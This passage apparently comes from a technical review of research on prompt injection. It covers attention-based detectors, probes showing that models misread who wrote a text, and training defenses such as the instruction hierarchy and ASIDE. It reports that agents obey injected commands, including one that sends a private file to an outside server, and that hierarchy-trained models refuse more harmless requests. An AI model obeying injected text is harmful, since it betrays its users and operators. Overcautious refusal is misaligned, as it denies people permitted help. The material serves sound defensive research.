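Hung and colleagues tested the detector on two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection pairs ordinary language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, with injected instructions for other tasks. On this dataset, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 1.00 for four models and 0.99 for Gemma-2-9B. The other dataset, from the company deepset, contains clean and malicious prompts. Scores on it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99.

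Prompt-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognize injections from their text, scored 0.97 on the first dataset but only 0.75 on the second. A similar classifier from Protect AI scored 0.69 and 0.90. Hung and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier detector of up to 3.1% on the first dataset and 10.0% on the second. These percentages appear to be relative, since the rounded scores are 1.00 against 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.99 against 0.90 on the second.

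The deepset prompts come without an operator's instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied an arbitrary one that told the model to say a meaningless string. They also tried other texts in its place on a small Qwen2 model. Ordinary commands and questions gave an AUROC between 0.919 and 0.979, but so did several texts that contained no instruction, including the statement that today is Tuesday (0.965) and a string of random letters (0.967). The lowest score, for a definition of a sentence, was still 0.893.

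So an attack lowers the first span's share of attention even if that span contains no instruction. The drop must then come largely from the malicious text attracting attention, which fits the idea that the heads attend to anything resembling an instruction. The name "focus score" fits less well, because a high score can't mean that the model is focusing on its instruction if it doesn't have one.

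### Newer models and longer inputs

The basic effect holds in newer open models. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, ran Attention Tracker on six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They paired a developer's instruction with data containing an injection, using short, conventional tasks such as sentiment classification and translation. The average AUROC was 1.000 on every model.

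Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested the original five models and reproduced the deepset result, with an average AUROC of 0.97. They also fixed a bug in the published code that had misaligned the boundaries between instruction and data for some models. In their version, Llama-3-8B scored 0.92 on deepset rather than 0.99.

The published code also computes the focus score slightly differently from the paper's formula. It divides the instruction's share by the combined share of instruction and data, which leaves out attention sinks and role markers. In the earlier worked example, a sink cut the system prompt's plain share from about 20% to about 10%, but this ratio would have stayed at 20%. The ratio is probably the better measure of competition between the two texts, since a head that attends mostly to a sink isn't mistaken for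 a distracted one.

Kawasaki and Lee then tested the detector on AI agents, where the conflict is between a user's task and tool output. The average AUROC was 0.89 on attacks against a simulated email assistant and 0.72 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents with many tools. On AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long, structured tool results, it was 0.57, barely better than guessing. For Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.39, so attacked inputs tended to have higher focus scores than clean ones.

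Part of the problem could be that Attention Tracker picks its heads using short, artificial sentences. Kawasaki and Lee picked new heads using AgentDojo examples, but the average only rose to 0.62. A classifier that could use every head, including those whose attention to the user's task went up, reached 0.94. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of Qwen2-1.5B's heads gave the user's instruction a larger relative share under attack. Attention did change under injection, but much of the change was opposite to the distraction effect. The AgentDojo sample had only 51 inputs, and the signs for about a quarter of the heads were unstable, so the exact share of heads is uncertain.

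Kawasaki and Lee used no system prompt and say that this follows the original procedure. But Hung and colleagues describe placing the instruction in the system prompt for four models. Kawasaki and Lee may only mean that the original tests had no system prompt apart from the instruction. If they mean that the instruction was in the user's message, the original results are weaker evidence about the boundary between operator and user than they seem.

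In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called Rennervate on the attention from the first 32 tokens of a reply to each token of the external data. It identified injected inputs with 97.9% to 99.6% accuracy on five older models, while Attention Tracker reached 83.2% on Llama-3-8B. This shows that attention weights contain information about where an injection is. The paper is sometimes cited as further evidence of the shift, but a trained classifier can use any pattern that distinguishes injected tokens from others, so its accuracy isn't evidence that attention moved away from the user's instruction.

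### Whether the shift explains the override

An obvious objection to Attention Tracker is that it is circular. Hung and colleagues selected heads because their attention fell under attack, so we learn little from finding that it falls in those heads.

They have a good reply. They chose the heads with one toy instruction and one crude attack, and the same heads then worked on grammar correction, spam detection and other tasks, as well as on attacks that used different separators or none. For Qwen2, they compared the average fall in every head across the two test datasets and the artificial sentences. The size of the fall varied, but the heads with the largest falls were mostly the same. They also tested whether longer data alone could explain the low scores on Llama-3-8B, and found that the focus score fell only slightly as the data grew. The effect is therefore not an accident of 30 sentences.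 (A minor caveat is that $k = 4$ gave the best AUROC on deepset, one of the two test datasets. If they chose it for that reason, the result there is slightly flattering.)

But transfer doesn't show that the shift causes the override. The detection results compare inputs that contain an injected instruction with inputs that don't, without showing whether the model obeyed the instruction. If attention shifts just as much when the model resists, the shift can't decide the outcome.

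Qin and colleagues separated these cases. They ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B in a sentiment task, under six versions of the developer's instruction. With the plainest version, the model resisted 322 attacks. When the developer's template repeated the task or added an explicit safety rule, the model resisted all 500. Attention Tracker flagged every resisted attack under all six versions, so the attention heads it monitors had responded to the injected instruction even though the model carried on with the developer's task.

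They also trained two linear probes on how each head split its attention between instruction and data. One predicted whether an injection was present, and the other whether the model would follow it. For Qwen3-8B, the first probe typically used about 10 heads, nearly all of which attended less to the instruction when an injection was present. The second used between 100 and 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. The two sets of heads were largely different.

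Averaged over models and tasks, the obedience probe distinguished successful attacks from resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.953. The presence probe's score managed only 0.707 at the same job. So attention does contain a good signal of whether the model will obey, but most of that signal is outside the few heads that react most clearly to an injection. It isn't a simple matter of less attention to the developer's instruction, either. In some heads, more attention to that instruction counted as a sign that the model would disobey it. (The sign of a single weight in such a probe is hard to interpret, because many heads carry overlapping information.)

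Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found a closer link between the original detector and obedience. They tested 2,000 attacks on each of two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The task and the untrusted text were both in the user's message, so the experiment doesn't test the system prompt's authority. On the Qwen model, Attention Tracker distinguished successful attacks from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.691 for failed attacks. On the Gemma model, the figures were 0.887 and 0.636. The results on both models matched the attention view's second prediction, that attention shifts further when the model obeys.

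Another of their results counts against the possibility that the detector produces this pattern merely because successful attacks are more blatant. On the Qwen model, PIShield, a probe trained to recognize the presence of an injection, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on failed ones. If successful attacks were easier to spot in general, PIShield should have scored higher on them too.

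The wording of the attacks is a more serious worry. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that contained an extra line presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. Such a line could draw attention whether or not the model obeys. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, and the gap between successful and failed attacks was about the same on both models. The added lines therefore can't explain most of the gap on Qwen. The remaining attacks varied in length, source and type, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that these differences may have contributed.

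Both studies can be right. Qin and colleagues used standard attack templates in short tasks, where the injected instruction stands out and these heads attend to it even if the model then doesn't follow it. In Gupta and Tembey's more varied collection, many failed attacks barely changed the heads' attention. Strong attention to an injected instruction might then be common when a model follows it, but not enough to make the model follow it.

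Even a perfect correlation between the attention shift and obedience would not show which caused the other. In Mistral-Nemo, one of the models that Qin and colleagues mapped, the heads that signalled an injection were mostly in shallow layers, while those that predicted obedience were mainly in middle and deep ones. By a deep layer, the vector at the last position may already contain the model's choice of task. Its query would then match the instruction the model is about to follow, so the choice would cause the shift. This is less of a problem for early heads, because less computation precedes them, but on Qwen3-8B the heads that signalled an injection were the worse of the two groups at predicting what the model would do.

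These experiments also differ from a case in which a user overrides an operator. Their data was supposed to contain no instructions, so attention to an instruction in the data was a sign of trouble. In the French conversation, the user asks when the Revolution began, and the model has to read that request to answer it in any language. A head that finds the current task ought to put weight on the user's message even when the reply is in French. A low share of attention on the system prompt might be normal in such a conversation, so a detector like Attention Tracker could flag a good deal of ordinary use.

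## The view that the model misreads who is speaking

If attention to the user's message is normal, an override may instead begin when the model mistakes who wrote what. Ye and colleagues argue that a language model infers the source of a text more from how it sounds than from its role marker, so text from an untrusted source gains the authority of the role it resembles. They call this role confusion. For example, the model may follow a command hidden in a web page because the command reads like a user's request, even though it arrives under a tool marker.

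When researchers swapped instructions between the system prompt and the user's message, models often gave the same output. This behavior alone can't establish that the models failed to distinguish the two sources, because a model that distinguished them but had never learned to treat them differently would also give the same output. Ye and colleagues looked at the vectors inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

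### What misreading would do to attention

Keys and values can reflect trust only if the vectors they come from do. The earlier formula for the attention score split each vector into a content part $c_j$ and a role part $\rho_j$. Role confusion is a claim about what goes into the role part:

$$\rho_j = m_j + u_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the trace of the role marker and $u_j$ is the trace of other cues, such as wording and position. If the two traces point in roughly the same direction, the key matrix $W_K$ maps both to the same part of the key, so a query for trusted text matches either one. The value matrix mixes them in the same way.

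In the earlier worked example, adding 1.08 points to each system token's score was enough to balance the system prompt against the request for English. Suppose training has produced this role term, but the user phrases the request like an operator's rule and its tokens gain the same 1.08 points. The two additions cancel, so the request again gets about three times the system prompt's weight. Attention would measurably shift towards the user's instruction because the model misread who was speaking. The attention and misreading explanations can therefore both be true of the same reply.

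### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues measured roles with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal vectors. Ordinary conversations make poor training data for such a probe. User messages appear under user markers and also contain many questions, so the probe could learn to detect questions instead of markers.

They avoided this by using text with no conversational style. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two collections of text for training language models. They wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that many newer models write out before they answer). The five copies had identical words, so only the markers could account for differences between their vectors. Because assistant text normally follows a block of reasoning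 and so starts later in the sequence, they put random filler in front of the other copies to cancel out the difference in position.

They then ran the model on every copy and recorded the vector $h$ at each token of the passage, leaving out the markers themselves. For each layer they trained one probe to predict the role from that vector:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

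Training adjusts a vector $w_r$ and a number $b_r$ for each role $r$. The probabilities again come from softmax, so they sum to 1. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness", and use "Toolness" and "Systemness" for the tool and system roles. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages not used in training and also identified the roles in real, correctly marked conversations.

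### Text that keeps its role without its marker

Their first test used a short conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. They ran it with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole conversation inside user markers. The table gives the average probability that the probe at a middle layer assigned to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All under user markers |
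|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the last column, the reasoning stayed at 85% and had a Userness of only 2%, even though the reasoning and the answers should have lost their original roles. The middle column is stranger, because the probe had learned only the effect of markers and there were no markers to detect. Wording that resembles reasoning must therefore move the model's vectors in much the same direction as a reasoning marker does.

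One conversation about tomatoes is a small sample, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. This time they put the conversations under tool markers, to imitate an injection in a web page. These are the results for text that users had written:

| Model | Userness, user markers | Toolness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
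| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness under tool markers was at least 75% in every model. It would have been close to 0 if markers determined the role. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to relabel, and kept 85% to 98% of its "Assistantness" under tool markers.

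The markers do have some effect. In the last three models, the user role was roughly 17 to 23 times as probable as the tool role under user markers, but only 4 to 8 times under tool markers. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The numbers fit better with a weak boundary that wording usually outweighs.

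### Whether the misread role predicts obedience

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts the success of real attacks. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarize a Wikipedia page, which it fetched with a tool. The page contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it across 212 templates, some of which labeled the command as coming from a user or a tool. They measured the Userness of the command's own tokens before the model generated anything.

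Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when Userness was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest. Templates that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating who was speaking changed how the model represented the same command.

A claim like that might also make the model more likely to obey regardless of its effect on Userness. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both Userness and the claimed role. With the claimed role held fixed, each extra 10 points of Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. For a command that claimed to come from the assistant, the fitted formula gives a 17% chance of success at 10% Userness and a 70% chance at 50% Userness. Userness is therefore unlikely to be just a proxy for the claim. But templates with the same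 claim differed in formatting, which could affect obedience other than through Userness.

Their best evidence that role confusion causes prompt injection comes from an attack they designed to imitate a model's reasoning. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they reworded the text so that it made the same argument but no longer resembled that reasoning. But rewording can change more than a text's apparent role. A cleaner experiment would leave the text alone and alter the role signal inside the model, but their experiments all change the text. In a plain-language conclusion, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, they say only that role confusion is "linked to" prompt injection.

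Gupta and Tembey rebuilt the probes for the Qwen and Gemma models from their detection study and measured the Systemness of untrusted text inside a user's message. The AUROCs ranged from 0.631 to 0.822. Gupta and Tembey call this part of their work exploratory, and it suggests that the signal is useful in newer models but not decisive.

### A readable role and a usable one

A probe may not detect the same information that the model uses. The probe learns the directions that separate markers on neutral web text. If conversational wording shifts a vector along those directions, the probe's output changes, even if another part of the vector still records the marker correctly. Later layers might use that other part. Ye and colleagues concede in a footnote that style and markers map to the same feature only "up to overlapping linear projections".

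One way to check is to train a probe on text whose wording and role conflict, and see whether it can still identify the role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *ASIDE* while testing a defense. Each prompt combined an instruction with data to process, but in half of them the researchers replaced the data with another instruction, so the probe could not identify a text's role from its wording alone. In ordinary Llama 3.1 8B models, a probe could reliably separate instructions from data, but only after several layers of processing.

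This counts against the strong form of role confusion, because it suggests that the model has the information and still sometimes follows instructions in the data. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though. The instruction always came before the data in these prompts, so the probe may have picked up on order. Zverev and colleagues also found a sign of confusion in the same model. A direction in its vectors that is active on instructions was active on 12% of all data tokens but on 39% of the tokens in instructions planted in the data. The model may therefore represent both "this is in the data section" and "this is an instruction", in which case its behavior depends on which one later layers use.

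### When a system prompt doesn't register as one

So far the evidence concerns users and tool output. The French conversation is different because the user's request for English both reads like a user's message and is marked as one. If misreading explains why the model answers in English, the model must be misreading the operator's instruction.

Ye and colleagues have some evidence that this can happen. They removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt at token 100. The probe gave that system prompt a Systemness of about 5%, while unmarked text at the very start of the sequence came close to 100%, so position was the dominant cue for this role. The test covers only gpt-oss-20b, and operators normally put the system prompt first rather than in the middle of a conversation. But Systemness also fell quickly with position when the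 system prompt did come first, so the model may not treat the later sentences of a long system prompt as the operator's.

They also ran one test of the conflict between system prompt and user text, using 160 prompts in which the two gave incompatible instructions. They used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user. The AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens and 0.52 for one trained on shuffled outcomes. This is the most relevant result for an operator, but it is modest. The model's representation of roles is evidently related to which instructions it follows, but with an AUROC of 0.74, the ratio still fails to predict the reply in many conflicts.

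### Shortcuts that stand in for roles

A model might learn to rely on position because it is an easier signal than a marker. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens during training, focusing on the boundary between the system prompt and user text.

They began with a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to respect the instruction hierarchy. The system prompts set limits, such as declining to recommend specific investments, and the users made requests that crossed them. Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to disregard the limits, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Only the operator may lift these limits. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system prompt. The trained version refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Training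 had made it safer while nearly erasing its sensitivity to who was speaking, which suggests that it had learned to refuse whenever it met that kind of sentence. (A system prompt that sets a limit and then cancels it is contradictory, so refusing isn't clearly wrong.)

To rule out the possibility that the model had simply memorized attacks, the researchers next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system prompt set a task, and the user's text could be read as either material for that task or a separate instruction. The correct response always treated it as material. The researchers then tested the model on attacks against a system prompt that restricted access with a password. The share of attacks it handled correctly rose from 10% to 90% on one set and from 4% to 33% on a harder one.

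Swapping the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, however, barely changed the outputs. The model had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appear. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut and raised the score on the harder set to 72%.

The improved model used another shortcut. It resisted every attack of a simple type when the key instruction opened the system prompt. When a little general text came first, such as a sentence telling the model that it is an AI assistant, it resisted fewer than half of them. The same text placed after the key instruction reduced its resistance much less. Putting blank filler tokens in front also weakened the instruction, as did changing its position numbers without changing its words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gave priority to whatever was closest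 to the start and treated everything after it, whether from the operator or the user, as roughly equal.

This result bears on attention because Wang and colleagues updated only the query and key matrices, so training could directly change where heads read but not how they turned a token into a value. Position was evidently easy for those queries and keys to match on. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes models good at marking the first tokens, perhaps through attention sinks, whereas role markers appear in far less of the training data.

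### Strengthening the role signal

If markers are too weak a signal, the role could be encoded in every token. Wang and colleagues tried this by leaving a gap in the position numbers. If the system prompt ends at position 8, the user's section might start at 521 instead of 9. Llama models use position to rotate queries and keys, so the gap changes attention scores but does not change the values. After training with the gap on the original examples, Llama's score on attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 33% to 62%, and on attempts to hijack the password check from 33% to 37%. On another set it fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy with ordinary users dropped by one or two points. Training the markers' own vectors made little difference.

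Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, developed the learned role vectors mentioned earlier, with one for each of four roles: system, user, data and output. For a token with starting vector $e_j$ and role vector $g_b$, the first layer computes (leaving out normalisation and position):

$$k_j = W_K(e_j + g_b), \qquad v_j = W_V(e_j + g_b)$$

Queries change in the same way. If the reading token has starting vector $e_i$ and role vector $g_a$, the score becomes

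$$s_{ij} = \frac{\bigl(W_Q(e_i + g_a)\bigr) \cdot \bigl(W_K(e_j + g_b)\bigr)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, $(W_Q g_a) \cdot (W_K g_b)/\sqrt{d}$, doesn't depend on the words, so it can raise the score of every system token by the same amount, as the operator in the French example needs. The value also gets a fixed addition. Training still determines which roles are favored.

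Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instruction data and tested it against injections in third-party data. Average resistance rose from 50.60% with special markers to 66.35% with role vectors. When the training data also contained attacks, both versions resisted nearly all attacks of the same kind, but role vectors raised resistance to attacks in new places from 82.93% to 90.26%. On a second benchmark, which included direct injection and attempts to extract the system prompt, the average gain was up to 18.68 points. General ability stayed about the same or improved, but two of the three models they checked became slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. They tested only single-turn conversations on models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, and they report limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defense.

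### Rotating the data

Zverev and colleagues' method, ASIDE, changes only the tokens that count as data. It splits each starting vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(-x_2, x_1)$. If $R$ is this rotation, a data token in the first layer has

$$q_j = W_Q R\, e_j, \qquad k_j = W_K R\, e_j, \qquad v_j = W_V R\, e_j$$

The formulas for an instruction token are the same but without $R$. Rotating the vector and then multiplying by $W_K$ is the same as multiplying the original vector by a different matrix, $W_K R$. So the first layer in effect has separate query, key and value matrices for data, without adding parameters.

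Suppose a word's starting vector is $(3, 1)$, $W_K$ leaves it unchanged, and a head looks for the word with the query $(3, 1)$. In an instruction, the word gets a dot product of $9 + 1 = 10$. If the word is data, ASIDE rotates its vector to $(-1, 3)$ and the dot product is $-3 + 3 = 0$, so the head no longer finds it. A role vector would instead have added something to the 10. The effect is less clean with real matrices, and training can partly undo either change. In Llama 3.1 8B, training undid the role vectors more. With both methods, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input. By the later layers, the probe did about as well on the model with role vectors as on an ordinary model, but it still did better on the ASIDE model.

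Zverev and colleagues trained six models on the same ordinary instruction data, without examples of attacks. To measure separation, they inserted an unrelated instruction either in the instruction section, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where the model should ignore it. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over standard models that already had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. On one benchmark of injections in third-party text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

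The method helped less against direct attacks, in which a user tries to break the system prompt's rule. Average attack success fell from about 45% to 37% on one benchmark and from 56% to 47% on another, but barely moved on a third and stayed at 72% on the fourth. In the separation test, Mistral 7B carried out 25.3% of legitimate instructions, down from 45.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B carried out 63.0%, down from 70.3%, although Qwen3 8B improved. Zverev and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to a brittle measure, since the model's score on a general benchmark rose slightly.

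They also retested role vectors and found no consistent gain. Wu and colleagues had reported an improvement of nearly 16 points on Llama 2 13B, but in the retest the model's average resistance to the same family of attacks rose only from 54.7% to 55.8%. The two studies used similar but not identical training data, so the benefit of role vectors seems to depend on details that neither paper identifies.

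One of their experiments tested whether models use a role signal or merely carry it. They took ASIDE models and 1,000 prompts with an instruction planted in the data, and gave the tokens of that instruction their unrotated vectors, without changing the words, their order or the markers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of planted instructions that the model followed almost doubled. So the role signal does affect whether this model follows an instruction, a question that the probe studies leave open. The result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's failures come from misreading roles, because an ordinary model never had such a signal.

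ASIDE was tested with only two roles, and in the direct attacks everything the user wrote counted as data. That suits a password checker, but in the French conversation both the question about the Revolution and the request for English would count as data. A model that never acted on data would neither answer the question nor switch to English. Zverev and colleagues suggest a further rotation for each extra level of authority. The model could then distinguish the operator's words from the user's at every token, but it would still have to learn to follow the user's instructions unless they conflict with the operator's.

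## The view that training decides whom the model obeys

According to the third explanation of instruction override, post-training determines whether a transformer favors the operator, the user, or whoever spoke last. The architecture allows any of these, because a model can learn to use a role marker to raise the attention scores of the system prompt, of the user's message or of neither. Post-training is the stage in which a developer turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chatbot. If the model sees too few conflicts in which the operator should win, it might interpret both instructions correctly, identify who gave each one, and still follow the user.

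Ordinary post-training could even make a model more likely to follow the user over the system prompt, because it rewards the model for doing what the user asks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, note that such training can nudge models to comply with malicious requests. Developers can also choose whose instructions the model is rewarded for following. For example, *HIPO* includes a comparison model rewarded only for how well it serves the user. If this explanation is right, changing the training examples should change whose instructions the model follows, even with the same architecture and prompt.

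### How hierarchy training works

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposed training a model on examples of instructions with different ranks. It divided the lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If the operator sets up a car-sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned and the bot should comply. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, the request is misaligned. The user's request for English in the French conversation is misaligned only because the operator's system prompt asked for French.

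For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues took a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines". They spread the pieces over the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to give the reply it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions they did the opposite, and trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. With $S$ for the system prompt and $U$ for the user's instruction, the target reply $y^*$ comes from

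$$y^* \sim P(y \mid S + U) \;\text{ if aligned}, \qquad y^* \sim P(y \mid S) \;\text{ if misaligned}$$

where $S + U$ means both as a single system instruction. In both cases the model sees $S$ and $U$ in their usual places, and supervised training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y^*_t \mid S, U, y^*_{<t})$$

In the earlier example, "La" had a probability of 17% after the user asked for English. If the target reply starts with "La", that token adds $-\ln 0.17 = 1.77$ to the loss. Raising its probability to 87% would cut this to 0.14. Training can raise the probability by changing any weight that affects it. It might strengthen a query that matches system markers, weaken the values of the request for English, or change a feed-forward layer. The training explanation therefore does not specify which part of the model changes.

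When the operator asked for a translation or a summary, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in the text as misaligned. They generated the target replies with an extra system message telling the model to handle such instructions as data, discarded the cases where the injection still worked, and trained the model without that message. They also treated every instruction in web search results as misaligned. When a user's instruction left no sensible way to continue, the target reply was a refusal.

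They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain in protecting the system prompt from extraction. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data, such as injections through tools other than web browsing. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well than training. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke such refusals, one of which used requests that only looked like attacks.

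Because the comparison model had the same architecture, these results are good evidence that training can change whose instructions a model follows, but they don't show that the model learned to compare ranks. It could have learned to refuse certain kinds of sentence no matter who wrote them, like the hierarchy-trained GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Rewarding the reply instead of copying it

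Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and training makes the successful ones more likely. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, define success with sets of acceptable replies. Start with all possible replies, $\mathcal{B}_0$, and go down the ranks. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of replies that satisfies rank $i$, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

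The operator's instruction leaves only French replies. The user's request for English has no overlap with them, so the rule ignores it. (The rule has to treat the user's instructions one at a time. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ required both English and the date of the Revolution, the model would be free to ignore the question as well.)

In training, a second model writes a message meant to make the model being trained break a higher-ranked instruction. It tests the message and revises it. A short Python program then checks the replies, for example by looking for a banned word. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple so that a failure would come from the conflict between instructions, not from the difficulty of the task. The attacks became harder as the model improved.

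They also included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these examples, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831. The model trained without them would have looked better on a benchmark that contains only conflicts.

The table shows the share of correct responses from GPT-5-Mini before and after this training. Most operators use the developer role.

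| Boundary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| User against tool output | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The first three rows come from conversations that people wrote while attacking earlier OpenAI models, and the last comes from a fixed set of injections. The third row is odd because, if the model had learned a general rule about rank, we might expect some improvement between the top two ranks as well. It may have learned something narrower, such as distrust of instructions from users and tools.

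Paid testers who could refine their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained one. But when another model was trained specifically to attack the new version, it became steadily more successful. The training also made the model worse in ordinary use, as the share of chat comparisons it won against an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

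The choice of training examples also matters. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into goals, roughly what to do, and constraints, roughly how to do it. It reports that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it on such conflicts significantly improved their handling of the hierarchy on realistic tasks outside the training data, with almost no average change on tasks without a conflict. Adding the examples to the existing training sets also helped.

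### One benchmark, eight models

If training decides the outcome, models with different training should resolve the same conflict differently. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using conflicts between the system prompt and the user's text. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about language, formatting, tone, word choice and the like, and a program to check which instruction each reply followed. One pair conflicts over whether to use English or Spanish, and another over English or Chinese, so both are similar to the French conversation.

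Each pair appears in four conditions, shown here for English and Spanish.

| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| A | English | Task |
| B | None | Spanish, then task |
| C | English | Spanish, then task |
| D | No instruction | English, Spanish, then task |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also swapped the two instructions, so that a bias toward English alone couldn't give a model a high score. They used 50 tasks, and in condition C they combined five ways of phrasing the system prompt with five ways of phrasing the user's message. This came to 114,800 prompts per model.

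In conditions A and B, where nothing conflicts with the instruction, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. In condition C, however, the system compliance rate ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 for the best model. The low scores therefore don't come from an inability to write Spanish or produce a numbered list.

### Why the same-channel control matters

A system compliance rate of 0.60 looks like moderate respect for the operator. But the system prompt also comes first, and a model might follow whichever instruction comes first 60% of the time even when the user wrote both. Condition D measures this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues subtract the rate at which the model follows the first instruction in condition D from its compliance in condition C, using the plainest phrasing of the system prompt:

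$$\text{channel effect} = \text{SCR}_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{first}}$$

The hypothetical model with 0.60 in both conditions would have a channel effect of zero, because moving the instruction into the system prompt made no difference. The eight real models fall into three groups. The last column gives the share of replies in condition C that explicitly mentioned the conflict without refusing.

| Model | Channel effect | Group | Mentions the conflict |
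|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Favors system prompt | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Favors system prompt | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Favors system prompt | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | No clear effect | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | No clear effect | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Disfavors system prompt | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Disfavors system prompt | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Disfavors system prompt | 5.9% |

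Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the method because its chat template has no system role and puts the operator's text into the user's turn. There should therefore be little or no channel effect, and there is almost none. The model's output often mentioned that its instructions conflicted, but this didn't lead it to follow the operator's.

The negative scores are more surprising, because a model that couldn't tell the system prompt from user text should score about zero. When two instructions conflicted, the two Llama models were less likely to follow the first one if it was in the system prompt than if both were in the user's message. They evidently responded to the difference between the channels, but in the wrong direction, which counts against the idea that they simply fail to register the system prompt as separate.

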